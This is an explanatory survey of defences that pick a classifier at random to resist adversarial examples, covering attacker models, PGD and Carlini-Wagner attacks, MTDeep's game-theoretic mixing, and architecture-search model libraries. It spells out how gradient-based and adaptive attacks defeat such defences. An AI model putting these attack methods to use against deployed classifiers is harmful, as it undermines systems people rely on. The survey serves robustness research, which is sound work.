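# Choosing a classifier at random as a defence against adversarial examples: small model pools, libraries built by architecture search, and their limits

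## Adversarial examples, the attacker, and what random selection means

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers. An attacker might change the pixels of a photograph too faintly for a person to notice, or paste a few small stickers on a road sign, so that the model misidentifies the object or sign. Researchers have proposed many defences since Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. In one family of defences, the defender keeps several classifiers and picks one at random for each input, so the attacker has to prepare the input without knowing which one will classify it. Some versions build the collection with neural architecture search, which automates the design of networks.

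*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of automated attacks on published defences, sorts most defences into three kinds: training the model on adversarial examples, adding a separate detector that rejects suspicious inputs, and cleaning the input before it reaches the model. Picking a model at random requires none of these, although a defender can combine it with any of them. Its value depends on whether the models in the collection misclassify the same altered inputs.

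### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, here usually an image coded as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network computes a score, called a logit, for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x to produce x' = x + δ. If y is the correct label for x, then x' is an adversarial example when f(x') ≠ y and the size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

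The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L0 norm counts the pixels the attacker changed. A common L∞ budget for small colour images is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about eight of the 256 brightness levels. Much smaller changes can be enough. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report an extreme case in which they misled a large image classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

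These budgets are a simplification. A malware writer, for instance, needs the altered program to remain harmful but has no particular reason to keep the alteration small. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that norm limits match real threats imperfectly, but defend them because they make robustness measurable and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Withstanding attacks within these limits does not show that a model would withstand realistic ones.

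An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it succeeds only if the classifier returns a particular wrong label t that the attacker chose in advance. Below, "fooling" a model means making it return any wrong label, unless stated otherwise.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The strongest general attacks use gradients. Training a network relies on a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and on its gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would change the loss. An attacker who has the network can instead compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss.

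Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that nudge many times. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss L, moves every pixel a small step η in the direction that raises the loss, and then pulls back any pixel that has strayed past the limit. For an L∞ budget the update is

δ ← clip(δ + η · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε).

After a few dozen rounds the loss usually levels off, and the attacker can start again from another random point in case the first run got stuck. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that PGD comes close to the best any attack can do with gradients alone. They also used PGD in a defence called adversarial training,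 which generates PGD examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

PGD searches for the largest error within a fixed perturbation budget, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a given error. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), where g compares the logit of the target label t with the highest logit among all other labels. While another label leads, g is positive and pushes the search towards t. Once t leads, g stops pushing and the search can focus on shrinking δ. The constant c balances the two aims, and the attacker finds a good value by binary search. Another setting, κ, requires t to lead by a margin, which makes the perturbation larger. Carlini and Wagner built the attack to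 test defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%, and the new attack succeeded on every image.

### What the attacker may know

A claim that a defence works means little unless we know what information the attacker has. For a defender with several models, it helps to separate four cases.

The weakest attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. He can submit inputs and use the returned labels to locate the boundary between classes, or train a substitute model and attack that. Work on random selection still often assumes this attacker. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) combines a random subset of small classifiers for each input and measures success by how many queries an attacker needs before an attack succeeds. Its tests use synthetic data.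 Randomness plausibly helps here, since repeated queries no longer give consistent answers, but requiring more queries does not rule out a successful perturbation.

An attacker may instead have only one model. Manufacturers often install the same network in every unit of a product, so anyone who buys a unit can extract the network and study it. Song, Yan and Tan (2019) started from this situation in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*. They crafted adversarial examples for one network and tested them on newly trained networks that the attacker had never seen.

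A better-informed attacker knows the architecture and weights of every model in the pool from which the defender draws. He can look for a single perturbation that fools all of them, and if he finds one, he needs no further information. Otherwise, he has to decide which models to fool, and knowing how often the defender uses each would help him choose.

The fourth attacker also knows the selection probabilities and lacks only the current draw. This is what "white-box" normally means for randomised defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give their attacker the architecture, the weights, the defence and the distribution of its randomness, but not the random values drawn at test time. In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) use a similar attacker, who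 can read everything about the model but cannot touch the random seeds.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and adaptive attacks

The reason for assuming that the attacker knows so much comes from cryptography. Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, holds that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and a defence that depends on a secret design fails permanently once someone learns it.

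Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for anything that the defender of a classifier keeps secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Randomness drawn afresh for each input meets both conditions, provided that the attacker is assumed to know its distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. By the same standard, the defender can legitimately keep secret which model will handle the next input. Keeping the list of models secret is much more doubtful, because replacing the list means training new networks.

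A defence should therefore be tested with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that defence. Even if an existing attack fails at its default settings, an adaptive one may succeed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means that they made gradients less useful to the attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen more defences, although the original papers had already tried to run adaptive attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns attacks on language models through hidden instructions, reports that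 many academic evaluations in that field still use attacks that take no account of the defence. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes adaptive attacks as largely unexplored for attackers who see only a model's outputs, so favourable results in that setting should be read with some care.

Randomness can make gradients less useful to an attacker, because the gradient computed on one draw may point in a different direction from the gradient on the next. Athalye and colleagues address this by averaging the gradient over many draws and following the average. Against a finite pool, the attacker can compute the average exactly, without sampling, by weighting each model's loss by its selection probability. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that even this can miss a perturbation that would have worked, so a defence that survives it may still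 be weak. A better attack can therefore lower a system's robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs it classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. No later experiment can raise that figure for the same system and budget.

### Random selection and its neighbours

Suppose the pool holds M models, f₁ to f_M. Under random selection, the system picks model f_i with probability α_i and returns f_i(x), where the α_i add up to 1. The defender draws the model independently of x, so the attacker cannot influence the draw by choosing the input. The result is a randomised ensemble. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines a randomised classifier more generally, as one that assigns each input a probability distribution over labels. An ordinary classifier is the special case that puts all the probability on one label.

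A deterministic ensemble of the same M models runs all of them on every input and adds up their scores or takes a vote. The same input always gets the same answer, so the attacker faces one large fixed classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that random selection needs only 1/M of the computation for each input, although the defender must store all the models either way. This saving in computation is a large part of its appeal for small devices. The scheme of Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues falls between the two, since it draws several classifiers and combines them.

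A defender can also introduce randomness by adding small random numbers to a single network's input, its weights, or both. In 2019, Potdevin and colleagues compared these variants, along with ensembles of randomly perturbed copies of one network, on the ImageNet validation photographs. They were surprised to find that the simplest variant, noise on the input alone, did best. Randomised smoothing averages one model's answers over many noisy copies of the input, which yields a provable guarantee within a radius that is usually very small. All these methods rely on one trained network. Random selection draws from separate models, in the hope that they differ from one another more than a network differs from its own noisy copies.

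Transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, weakens that hope. Song and colleagues measured it on handwritten digits, small photographs and German traffic signs, and found that examples built for the original network fooled a new one 7% to 17% of the time. These low rates are encouraging for a defender, but they apply to an attacker who had only the original network and did not try to fool the new ones.

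Neural architecture search (NAS) is a way to obtain models that differ. A network's architecture is the number, type and width of its layers and how they connect. Engineers used to design architectures by hand. In NAS, a program proposes candidates, estimates how well each would perform on a stated objective, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Training every candidate from scratch would take a great deal of computation, so many searches instead train one supernet, a large network from which the program can extract many smaller ones that share its weights. A defender can collect the networks a search produces into a model library, a pool built in advance for variety.

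### The attacker's best expected success

Against a randomised ensemble the same altered input may fail on one occasion and succeed on the next. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) draws the consequence that one can no longer speak of a fixed set of adversarial examples, and has to speak of a rate of success. For one input x with correct label y, the attacker's best expected rate is

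S(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢ αᵢ · 1{fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y}.

The term 1{…} equals 1 if model i errs on the perturbed input and 0 otherwise. S(x) is the largest total selection probability of the models that a single allowed perturbation can fool. Averaging S(x) over all inputs and subtracting the average from 1 gives the expected robust accuracy. In practice, researchers cannot check every δ, so they report the largest total that their attack found.

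Suppose the defence picks one of three models, each with probability 1/3, and that all three label x correctly but the attacker can fool any one of them on its own. Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper suggests picturing the allowed perturbations as a disc around x, with a shaded patch for each model where it errs. The attacker must choose one point in this disc.

- If no two patches overlap, any point lies in one patch at most, and the attack succeeds with probability 1/3.
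- If two patches overlap somewhere but all three never do, the attacker picks a point in the overlap and succeeds with probability 2/3. It makes no difference whether one pair overlaps or all three pairs do, at different places.
- If all three patches share a point, that point is a common perturbation, and the attack succeeds every time. The draw no longer protects anything.

A majority vote among the same three models would always defeat the attack when there is no overlap, because two models remain correct, whereas random selection fails a third of the time. With an overlap of two, the vote fails if both fooled models give the same wrong label, while random selection is still correct for one input in three.

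The fourth attacker can do better than the third when the probabilities are unequal. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and that one perturbation fools only the first model while another fools only the second and third. An attacker who assumes equal probabilities will choose the second perturbation, which fools more models, and succeed 40% of the time. One who knows the probabilities will choose the first and succeed 60% of the time.

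The success rate also applies to a single attempt. If the system draws a new classifier each time and the attacker can resubmit the same input, a success rate of 1/3 gives about a 70% chance of at least one success in three tries. One success may be enough to get a malicious file past a filter, but a car's camera has to misread a sign for some time for an attack on it to work.

Random selection can help because the attacker must commit to δ before the defender draws a model. In the three-model example, each model can be fooled alone, so an attacker who saw the draw first could choose δ to fit the selected model and succeed every time. Keeping the draw secret reduces his success rate to 1/3 if no patches overlap and to 2/3 if at most two do, but leaves it at 1 if a common perturbation exists. MTDeep, an early scheme of this kind, relies on the first case or something near it, and later theory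 of randomised ensembles concerns how often real networks come close to it.

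## The view that an unpredictable choice of model protects

An attacker who runs PGD, a gradient attack, against one network fits the perturbation to that network's weights, so much of the effort may be wasted if the defender randomly selects a different network to classify the input. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) builds a defence on this idea, which comes from moving target defence, a software security strategy in which the defender keeps switching between systems so that an attacker's knowledge of any one system goes out of date.

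They argued that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used to generate the training examples, and that a detector for suspicious images is itself a classifier that an attacker can fool. Switching between networks is compatible with most other defences, so they offered MTDeep as an addition to them. They also argued that the defender must choose the selection probabilities carefully, because poor choices can be worse than not randomising at all.

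### A game with two models and two attacks

Suppose the defender has models A and B, and the attacker has two ready-made attacks, a and b. Each entry below is the share of images on which the attack fools the model that answers.

| What answers | Attack a | Attack b | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Model B alone | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Even draw of A or B | 55% | 55% | 55% |

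A defender limited to one model would choose B and lose 80% of the time, because the attacker would respond with b. If the defender instead draws A with probability p, attack a succeeds at the rate 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p, and attack b at the rate 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. Increasing p raises the first rate and lowers the second. They are equal at p = 1/2, where both are 55%, and any other p leaves one of them higher. At p = 1/2, the attacker cannot do better than 55% by knowing p or by alternating between a and b, since both attacks succeed at the same rate.

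The even split is best here only because of the numbers chosen. If attack b fooled B only 40% of the time, using B alone would limit the attacker to a 40% success rate, while attack a would succeed 55% of the time against an even split. The best mix would then use A for a quarter of the inputs, limiting both attacks to 37.5%. Including a weaker model can therefore help, but only in the right proportion.

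The 55% guarantee covers only attacks a and b. A third attack that fooled A 85% of the time and B 75% would succeed against the even draw 80% of the time, which is no improvement on using B alone. Whether an attacker can build such an attack on the whole pool depends on the networks, and the game doesn't model this because its list of attacks is fixed in advance.

### How MTDeep sets the probabilities

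MTDeep is a larger version of this game, with two kinds of user. A legitimate user submits an ordinary image and wants the right label, while an adversary picks one attack from a list and wants a wrong label. The defender cannot tell which kind of user has sent an image but has an estimate of how common each is, which makes this a Bayesian game. It is also a Stackelberg game, because the defender commits to a strategy first and the adversary responds after seeing it. The defender goes first because the system has to be running before anyone can attack it, and the adversary can watch it long enough to work out the probability of each model being chosen.

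To set up the game, the defender measures each network's accuracy on unaltered images, cᵢ. The defender then builds an attack against each network in turn, runs every attack against every network, and records the fooling rate e_{i,u}, the percentage of images on which attack u fools network i. With ρ as the share of inputs that come from adversaries and αᵢ as the probability of drawing network i, the problem is to maximise

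(1 − ρ) · Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ + ρ · (100 − v), subject to Σᵢ αᵢe_{i,u} ≤ v for every attack u,

where the αᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. The quantity v is the success rate of the adversary's best attack against the mix. Sengupta and colleagues write the problem with an extra yes-or-no variable for each attack, which marks the one the adversary chooses. The shorter form gives the same answer, because whatever the adversary gains the defender loses.

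When ρ is 0, the solution always uses the most accurate network. As ρ rises, it loses some accuracy on ordinary images and spreads the probability over networks that fail under different attacks. Because it can also put all the probability on one network, the optimal mix never does worse against the listed attacks than the best single network. Pinot and colleagues later studied a similar game in which the attacker can use any perturbation within the budget.

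MTDeep assumes a well-informed adversary, who knows the networks and the selection probabilities and is unaware only of which network has been drawn. It restricts his actions much more than his knowledge, since he can only choose from a list of attacks that each target one network.

### Differential immunity

Switching is pointless if every attack works equally well on every network. Sengupta and colleagues call the property that makes it worthwhile differential immunity: ideally, each attack defeats one network and leaves the others unharmed. They measure it as

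δ = min over u of (maxᵢ e_{i,u} − minᵢ e_{i,u} + 1) / (maxᵢ e_{i,u} + 1).

This δ is a score for the pool and is unrelated to the perturbation δ. For each attack, the numerator measures the difference in damage between the network it hurts most and the network it hurts least. The denominator lowers the score of attacks that do great damage to at least one network, and the added 1s prevent division by zero. The pool's score is the lowest score among the attacks. In the two-model game, attack a scores (90 − 20 + 1)/91 = 0.78 and attack b scores (80 − 30 + 1)/81 = 0.63, so the pool scores 0.63. A score near 0 means that some attack damages all the networks about equally.

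A high score can mislead because the formula uses only the two extremes. Suppose each of ten attacks fools nine of ten networks 90% of the time and never fools the remaining one, which is different for each attack. This pool has a perfect score of 1, but the defender's best strategy, choosing each network with equal probability, still loses 81% of the time. The score also covers only the attacks on the list, so a new attack that works on every network would bring it down.

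A genuinely high score is also hard to achieve. Sengupta and colleagues cite an early finding by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples still transfer between networks trained on separate portions of the data.

### MTDeep's results on digits and photographs

The first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and three quite different networks: a convolutional network (CNN), a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN). The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large gradient step where PGD takes many small ones, with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The first three rows below give the fooling rates that Sengupta and colleagues measured, in per cent. The last two are calculated by weighting those rates by the selection probabilities.

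| What answers | Attack built for CNN | Attack built for MLP | Attack built for HRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.4 | 52.5 | 25.4 |
| MLP | 63.6 | 98.0 | 61.9 |
| HRNN | 64.3 | 75.9 | 90.4 |
| Even draw | 72.1 | 75.5 | 59.2 |
| MTDeep's mix when all users are adversaries | 70.8 | 70.8 | 70.8 |

MTDeep's mix draws the CNN 27.4% of the time, the MLP 6.1% and the HRNN 66.5%, which makes the three attacks equally effective. The best single network, the CNN, misclassifies 88% of attacked digits in the worst case. An even draw lowers that to about 76%, and MTDeep's game-theoretic mix lowers it to 71%. The mix gives up little ordinary accuracy. By the measured rates, it would be right on 98.8% of unaltered digits, against 99.1% for the CNN. But a 71% error rate under attack is still far from secure, and Sengupta and colleagues say they do not intend MTDeep to be used alone. The pool's differential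 immunity was only 0.29, because the attack built for the CNN also fooled the other two networks about 64% of the time.

For ImageNet photographs, the MTDeep paper tested six well-known networks against universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that makes a given network misclassify most images it is added to, so an attacker needs to compute it only once per network. When every user was an adversary, MTDeep classified 42% of images correctly. The best single network, VGG-19, classified 22% correctly in its worst case, and choosing evenly among all six would have reached about 35%, according to the paper's table. The loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs was larger here, since MTDeep's mix would score about 92%, against 95.5% for ResNet-152, the most accurate network. The paper reports a differential immunity of 0.34, but its table gives about 0.40.

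In that experiment, a network's place in the mix depends on which attacks fool it as well as how often it is fooled. The mix never uses VGG-16, which is so similar to VGG-19 that an attack built for either one fools the other about 73% of the time. It uses CaffeNet for 17% of inputs, even though the attack built for CaffeNet fools it 93% of the time, because CaffeNet holds up comparatively well against some attacks that hurt the other networks.

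In a third experiment, Sengupta and colleagues combined MTDeep with adversarial training. They retrained the three digit networks on FGSM examples and gave the adversary a stronger attack, based on Carlini and Wagner's. That attack fooled the CNN 20% of the time, the MLP 10% and the HRNN 40%. Choosing among the three with equal probability is therefore fooled 23% of the time, which is worse than using the CNN alone. They report about 24% for MTDeep, but that figure fits the equal-probability choice. Solving the game from their table gives about 16%, with the CNN chosen about 60% of the time and the MLP the rest. None of these differences is reliable, because they ran the stronger attack on only 20 images, so one image changes a network's rate by five points.

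A later poster, *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Kambhampati and Chakraborti, 2019), reports that the method works even better with ensemble adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made for other networks. It also reports that attackers who see only outputs do worse against MTDeep than against its individual networks. But in the 2017 experiments, Sengupta and colleagues did not build a perturbation against the whole pool, and they attacked ordinary networks only with single-step or universal attacks, which are weaker than a long PGD run on each image.

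### Keeping most of the pool secret

MTDeep used networks of different designs. In *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) instead trained 10, 20 or 50 networks with the same architecture on the same data, varying only the random starting weights, and drew one at random for each query. They assume the attacker knows one network in the pool perfectly and nothing about the others, so the defence relies on adversarial examples failing to transfer from the known network to the one drawn.

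A targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack at its lowest strength reduced the accuracy of the network the attacker knew to zero on digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. A network drawn from a pool of ten still correctly classified 96.4% of the altered digits, 81.6% of the photographs and 73.5% of the signs. When the attacker raised the confidence setting κ to 20, which visibly damages the image, its accuracy fell to 52.9% on digits, 58.9% on photographs and 41.7% on signs.

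Zhou and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, apparently drawing one network for the attacker and one for the answer each time. Accuracy collapsed whenever the two were the same. With a pool of ten, that should happen once in ten repeats on average, but it seems not to have happened in the repeats behind the 81.6% average, because their accuracy varied by only about one point. Allowing for one such match puts the expected accuracy nearer 73%.

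They explain the protection by arguing that networks trained from different starting points end up with different decision boundaries. They used the spread of the networks' weights as a rough measure of this difference, and found the smallest spread on traffic signs, where the defence was weakest. This fits the explanation, but three datasets are weak evidence. Weight spread is also an indirect measure, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's outputs.

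Zhou and colleagues also tried a method that needs only one trained network. At each query, the defender adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. Against the weakest targeted attack, the noisy network classified 69.7% of photographs correctly, compared with none for the original. Its accuracy fell to 8.9% at κ = 5 and to 0.2% at κ = 10. The noise shifts the decision boundary slightly, which is enough to undo a perturbation that only just crosses it but not one that goes a little further.

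Weight noise looked much better in Zhou and colleagues' L∞ tests, with 77.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, against 71.7% for a random draw from ten networks. But the attack, a ten-step targeted PGD, was too weak to show much about either defence, since even the undefended network kept 43.5% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues mention a PGD attack that reduced another randomised defence to 0% at almost the same budget.

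Zhou and colleagues came closest to a joint attack in a test with a pool of 100 networks. The attacker built perturbations against a group of ten, and the defender answered with a different random ten or with a single network from that new group. Fooling ten networks at once took a considerably larger perturbation. At the lowest attack strength, the perturbations mostly failed against the new group, but from κ = 10 they transferred much more often. Zhou and colleagues never gave the attacker all 100 networks, arguing that the defender could always train more and keep those secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives a reason for caution. Attacks made on one retrained copy of a malware detector often failed against the original, but attacks made on several copies closed much of the gap.

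### Training small models to differ

Random starting weights leave the differences between networks to chance. *EI-MTD* (Qian, Shao and colleagues, 2020) instead trains the networks to differ. It is designed for edge devices, meaning cameras, phones and small servers that run a model near the source of the data. These devices cannot hold a large network, and small networks tend to be easier to fool.

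They began with a large network, ResNet-101, and trained it on adversarial examples in a data centre. They then used knowledge distillation, in which small student networks learn to reproduce the output of a large teacher, so that the students take on some of the teacher's robustness. To keep the students from becoming copies of one another, they trained all M of them together on the loss

L = (1/M) Σᵢ T²Jᵢ + λ · (largest cosine similarity between any two students' gradients).

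Jᵢ measures how far student i is from the teacher's output, and T is a temperature that softens that output so that it also shows how the teacher ranks the wrong labels. The gradients are taken with respect to the pixels, as an attacker would take them. A cosine similarity of 1 between two students means that the same small change to the image raises the loss of both, while −1 means that a change that raises one student's loss lowers the other's. The weight λ sets how strongly training discourages agreement between the gradients. Qian and colleagues replaced the maximum with a smooth approximation because gradient descent cannot handle the maximum directly.

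They made six students this way and put each one on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A controller receives each image and picks a device at random, with probabilities set by the same kind of Bayesian Stackelberg game as MTDeep's. When all inputs were adversarial, the probabilities ranged from 9% to 31%.

The attacker cannot see the students. He has five substitute networks, three of which share an architecture with a student. He crafts examples on each, submits them, and keeps the substitute that works best. Applying the reported probabilities to the table of PGD fooling rates gives him a success rate of about 59%, compared with about 69% for the best single student. The diversity term appears to matter more than the random choice of student. With the temperature fixed at 10, raising the term's weight, λ, from 0 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD from 27.3% to 55.7%.

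Qian and colleagues also claim that switching keeps the attacker from finding the best substitute, because the replies come from different networks. This is doubtful, since an attacker who submits enough examples from each substitute can use the average success rates to identify the one that works best against the mix. Qian and colleagues assume in their own game that he finds it. They did not test an attacker who knew the students, or one who crafted a single perturbation on all five substitutes together.

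*MorphStrata* (2026) applies the idea of varied students to networks that forecast time series such as electricity demand. It creates each student by perturbing randomly chosen parts of a teacher. In tests with FGSM, PGD and other attacks, students whose weights were further apart generally gave a better defence.

### More models, and stronger ones

A defender can also strengthen each model in the pool. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *AdvMS*, trained several networks of the same architecture from different random starts, all on adversarial examples, and activated one at random for each input. They reasoned that moderate adversarial training and a moderately sized pool should together protect better than a large amount of either, because each method alone gives diminishing returns and has its own drawback. Adversarial training with larger perturbations lowers accuracy on ordinary images,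 and a larger pool takes more memory.

Their CIFAR-10 results support this. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, a pool of five models cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 25% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than three points. Adversarial training alone lowered ordinary accuracy by about 15 points to reach the same attack success rate. Adding a second model brought a large improvement, and each further model added less. The gains from stronger adversarial training levelled off similarly.

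The benefit of adding models levels off even in a perfect pool, where no perturbation fools two models. Choosing among M such models with equal probability limits the attacker's success rate to 1/M, so the second model lowers it by 50 percentage points, the third by 17 and the tenth by only one. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between pools of 10, 20 and 50 models, and Sengupta and colleagues saw MTDeep's accuracy flatten as they added ImageNet networks. In a perfect pool, though, the attacker's success rate would approach zero as the pool grew. In MTDeep's ImageNet experiment it flattened near 58% with six networks, compared with 17% for a perfect pool of that size, so shared weaknesses account for most of the attacker's remaining success.

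Wang and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the models and let the attacker average the gradient over ten random draws before each step, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended for attacking randomised defences. Ten draws from a pool of five will usually include at least four of the models, so of the attacks used on these four schemes, this one came closest to targeting the whole pool. AdvMS still did better than switching or adversarial training alone. This is stronger evidence than a result from single-network attacks, but following the average gradient can miss a working perturbation, so it does not establish that no better perturbation existed.

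### The price of one answer

The practical advantage of all these schemes is that each prediction requires running only one model, which matters most on devices such as battery-powered cameras. Other designs run the whole pool. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), for example, describes a regularly renewed pool that combines its models' decisions to detect false readings.

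The saving reduces accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with the weakest targeted attack, a majority vote of ten networks classified 87.3% of altered photographs correctly, compared with 81.6% for one network drawn at random. For altered traffic signs, the figures were 84.8% and 73.5%. The attacker in these tests did not know most of the voting networks. When the attacker knew all ten and attacked them together, with a larger perturbation, the vote's accuracy fell to zero.

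Random selection still requires the defender to train every model in the pool. For AdvMS, that means repeating adversarial training, which is already slow, for each model. EI-MTD spreads storage across devices by keeping one model on each and sending the image to the selected device. Training and storing a handful of networks might be acceptable if they fail on different perturbations, but random restarts and hand-picked designs only partly achieved that variety.

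## The view that architecture search can supply enough different models

Networks that share a design and differ only in their random starting weights often fail on the same perturbations. Networks that also differ in depth, width and connections might draw the boundaries between classes in more varied places, so fewer perturbations would fool several of them at once. A search program can propose far more designs than engineers have produced by hand. DARTS, a popular search method, can choose from about 10²⁵ candidates, according to *Neural Ensemble Search via Bayesian Sampling* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

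The number of possible architectures is little evidence that a search can supply enough different models, because two networks with different designs can still fail on the same images. A defender needs networks with different weaknesses, and a search will find them reliably only if its objective rewards that difference.

### Searching for one network or for a library

Architecture search for robustness often aims to find a single better network. In *Anti-Bandit Neural Architecture Search for Model Defense*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues search over combinations of convolutions, denoising blocks, weight-free operations and Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges. They keep upper and lower estimates of each option's value and use the upper one to decide which options to abandon. *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures* (2021) reports architectures that beat widely used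 networks under several attacks on two datasets. Such a search produces one fixed classifier, which a white-box attacker can attack with PGD like any other.

A search for a library has to score candidate networks as a set. Let t_ij be the share of adversarial examples built for network i that also fool network j. One reasonable objective is to find M accurate networks with the lowest average t_ij across pairs of different networks. The search may then include a weak network, as MTDeep's mix did with CaffeNet.

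Rajagopal and Nirmala (2019), in *Strategies to architect AI Safety*, proposed a library of this kind, called Dynamic Neural Defense. An architecture search produces a set of convolutional networks and is meant to minimise transferability between them. The system then classifies each input with one network, or one small ensemble, drawn at random. They add other defences, including networks that clean the image or replace it with a similar one, and a detector that checks the sequence of queries for signs of an attack.

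The paper proposes a design but does not report training any networks or testing them against attacks. Its results section refers back to the ideas and diagrams. Rajagopal and Nirmala do not specify how the search should measure transferability or how many networks the library should hold. Evidence on whether such a library would work has to come from other systems, none of which used the proposed search.

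### Random architectures and small ensembles

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether architecture alone can make a network robust, without adversarial training. DARTS designs small building blocks, called cells, and stacks 20 of them to make a network. Devaguptapu and colleagues compared networks from DARTS and related search methods with hand-designed networks and with networks built from randomly sampled cells.

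They also built ensembles of smaller random networks with 20 cells in total, for example networks of 12, 6 and 2 cells. They trained the members separately, then trained a small additional network to combine their outputs. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and ten steps of PGD.

| Network | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 97.0 | 7.1 |
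| PC-DARTS, a later variant | 97.1 | 9.8 |
| One random DARTS-style network | 95.6 | 14.5 |
| Ensemble of small random networks | 93.8 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-18, hand-designed | 93.5 | 24.3 |
| DenseNet-169, hand-designed | 94.7 | 26.2 |

Searching for accuracy alone seems to have favoured fragile networks, since random designs from the same space did better under attack. The random designs' results were inconsistent, however, with a standard deviation of almost five points over four runs. The ensemble's results were much steadier, and it beat PC-DARTS by 12 points, but a single random network already beat PC-DARTS by about five. Some of the remaining gain may come from using shallower networks, and the comparison does not separate this effect from that of variety.

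The ensemble is also deterministic, and the attacker treats it as one network. The result therefore shows that a combination of random architectures can be harder to attack than one searched network, but not how often a perturbation that fools one member fools another. The ensemble still scored below an ordinary ResNet-18. Devaguptapu and colleagues concluded that the search methods were at fault, not the search space. They suggested searching for small networks that complement one another, but left that to future work.

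### Different designs compared with different starting weights

Shu and colleagues searched for a set of networks. They first train a supernet, whose weights all candidate architectures share, by updating one randomly chosen candidate at each step so that all receive comparable training. They then use the shared weights to quickly estimate how well any candidate would perform if trained separately. Their program samples several sets of three architectures, favouring architectures that are accurate and differ from one another, and keeps the set with the lowest estimated loss when the three networks' outputs are averaged.

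This lets a supernet supply candidates for a library with little computation, but the objective covers only accuracy on ordinary images, not transferability. The measure of dissimilarity is also indirect, because it compares the networks' losses. Two networks with very different losses must give different outputs, but two with the same loss may agree on everything or make entirely different mistakes.

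Shu and colleagues compared the sets of different architectures found by their search with copies of a single network trained from different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, three copies of the DARTS network disagreed, pair by pair, on 2.1% of unaltered test images, while the sets of different architectures disagreed on 2.3% to 2.6%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, the copies disagreed on 12.5% and the different architectures on 13.2% to 13.8%. Changing the architecture therefore added only slightly to the disagreement that random starting weights already produced.

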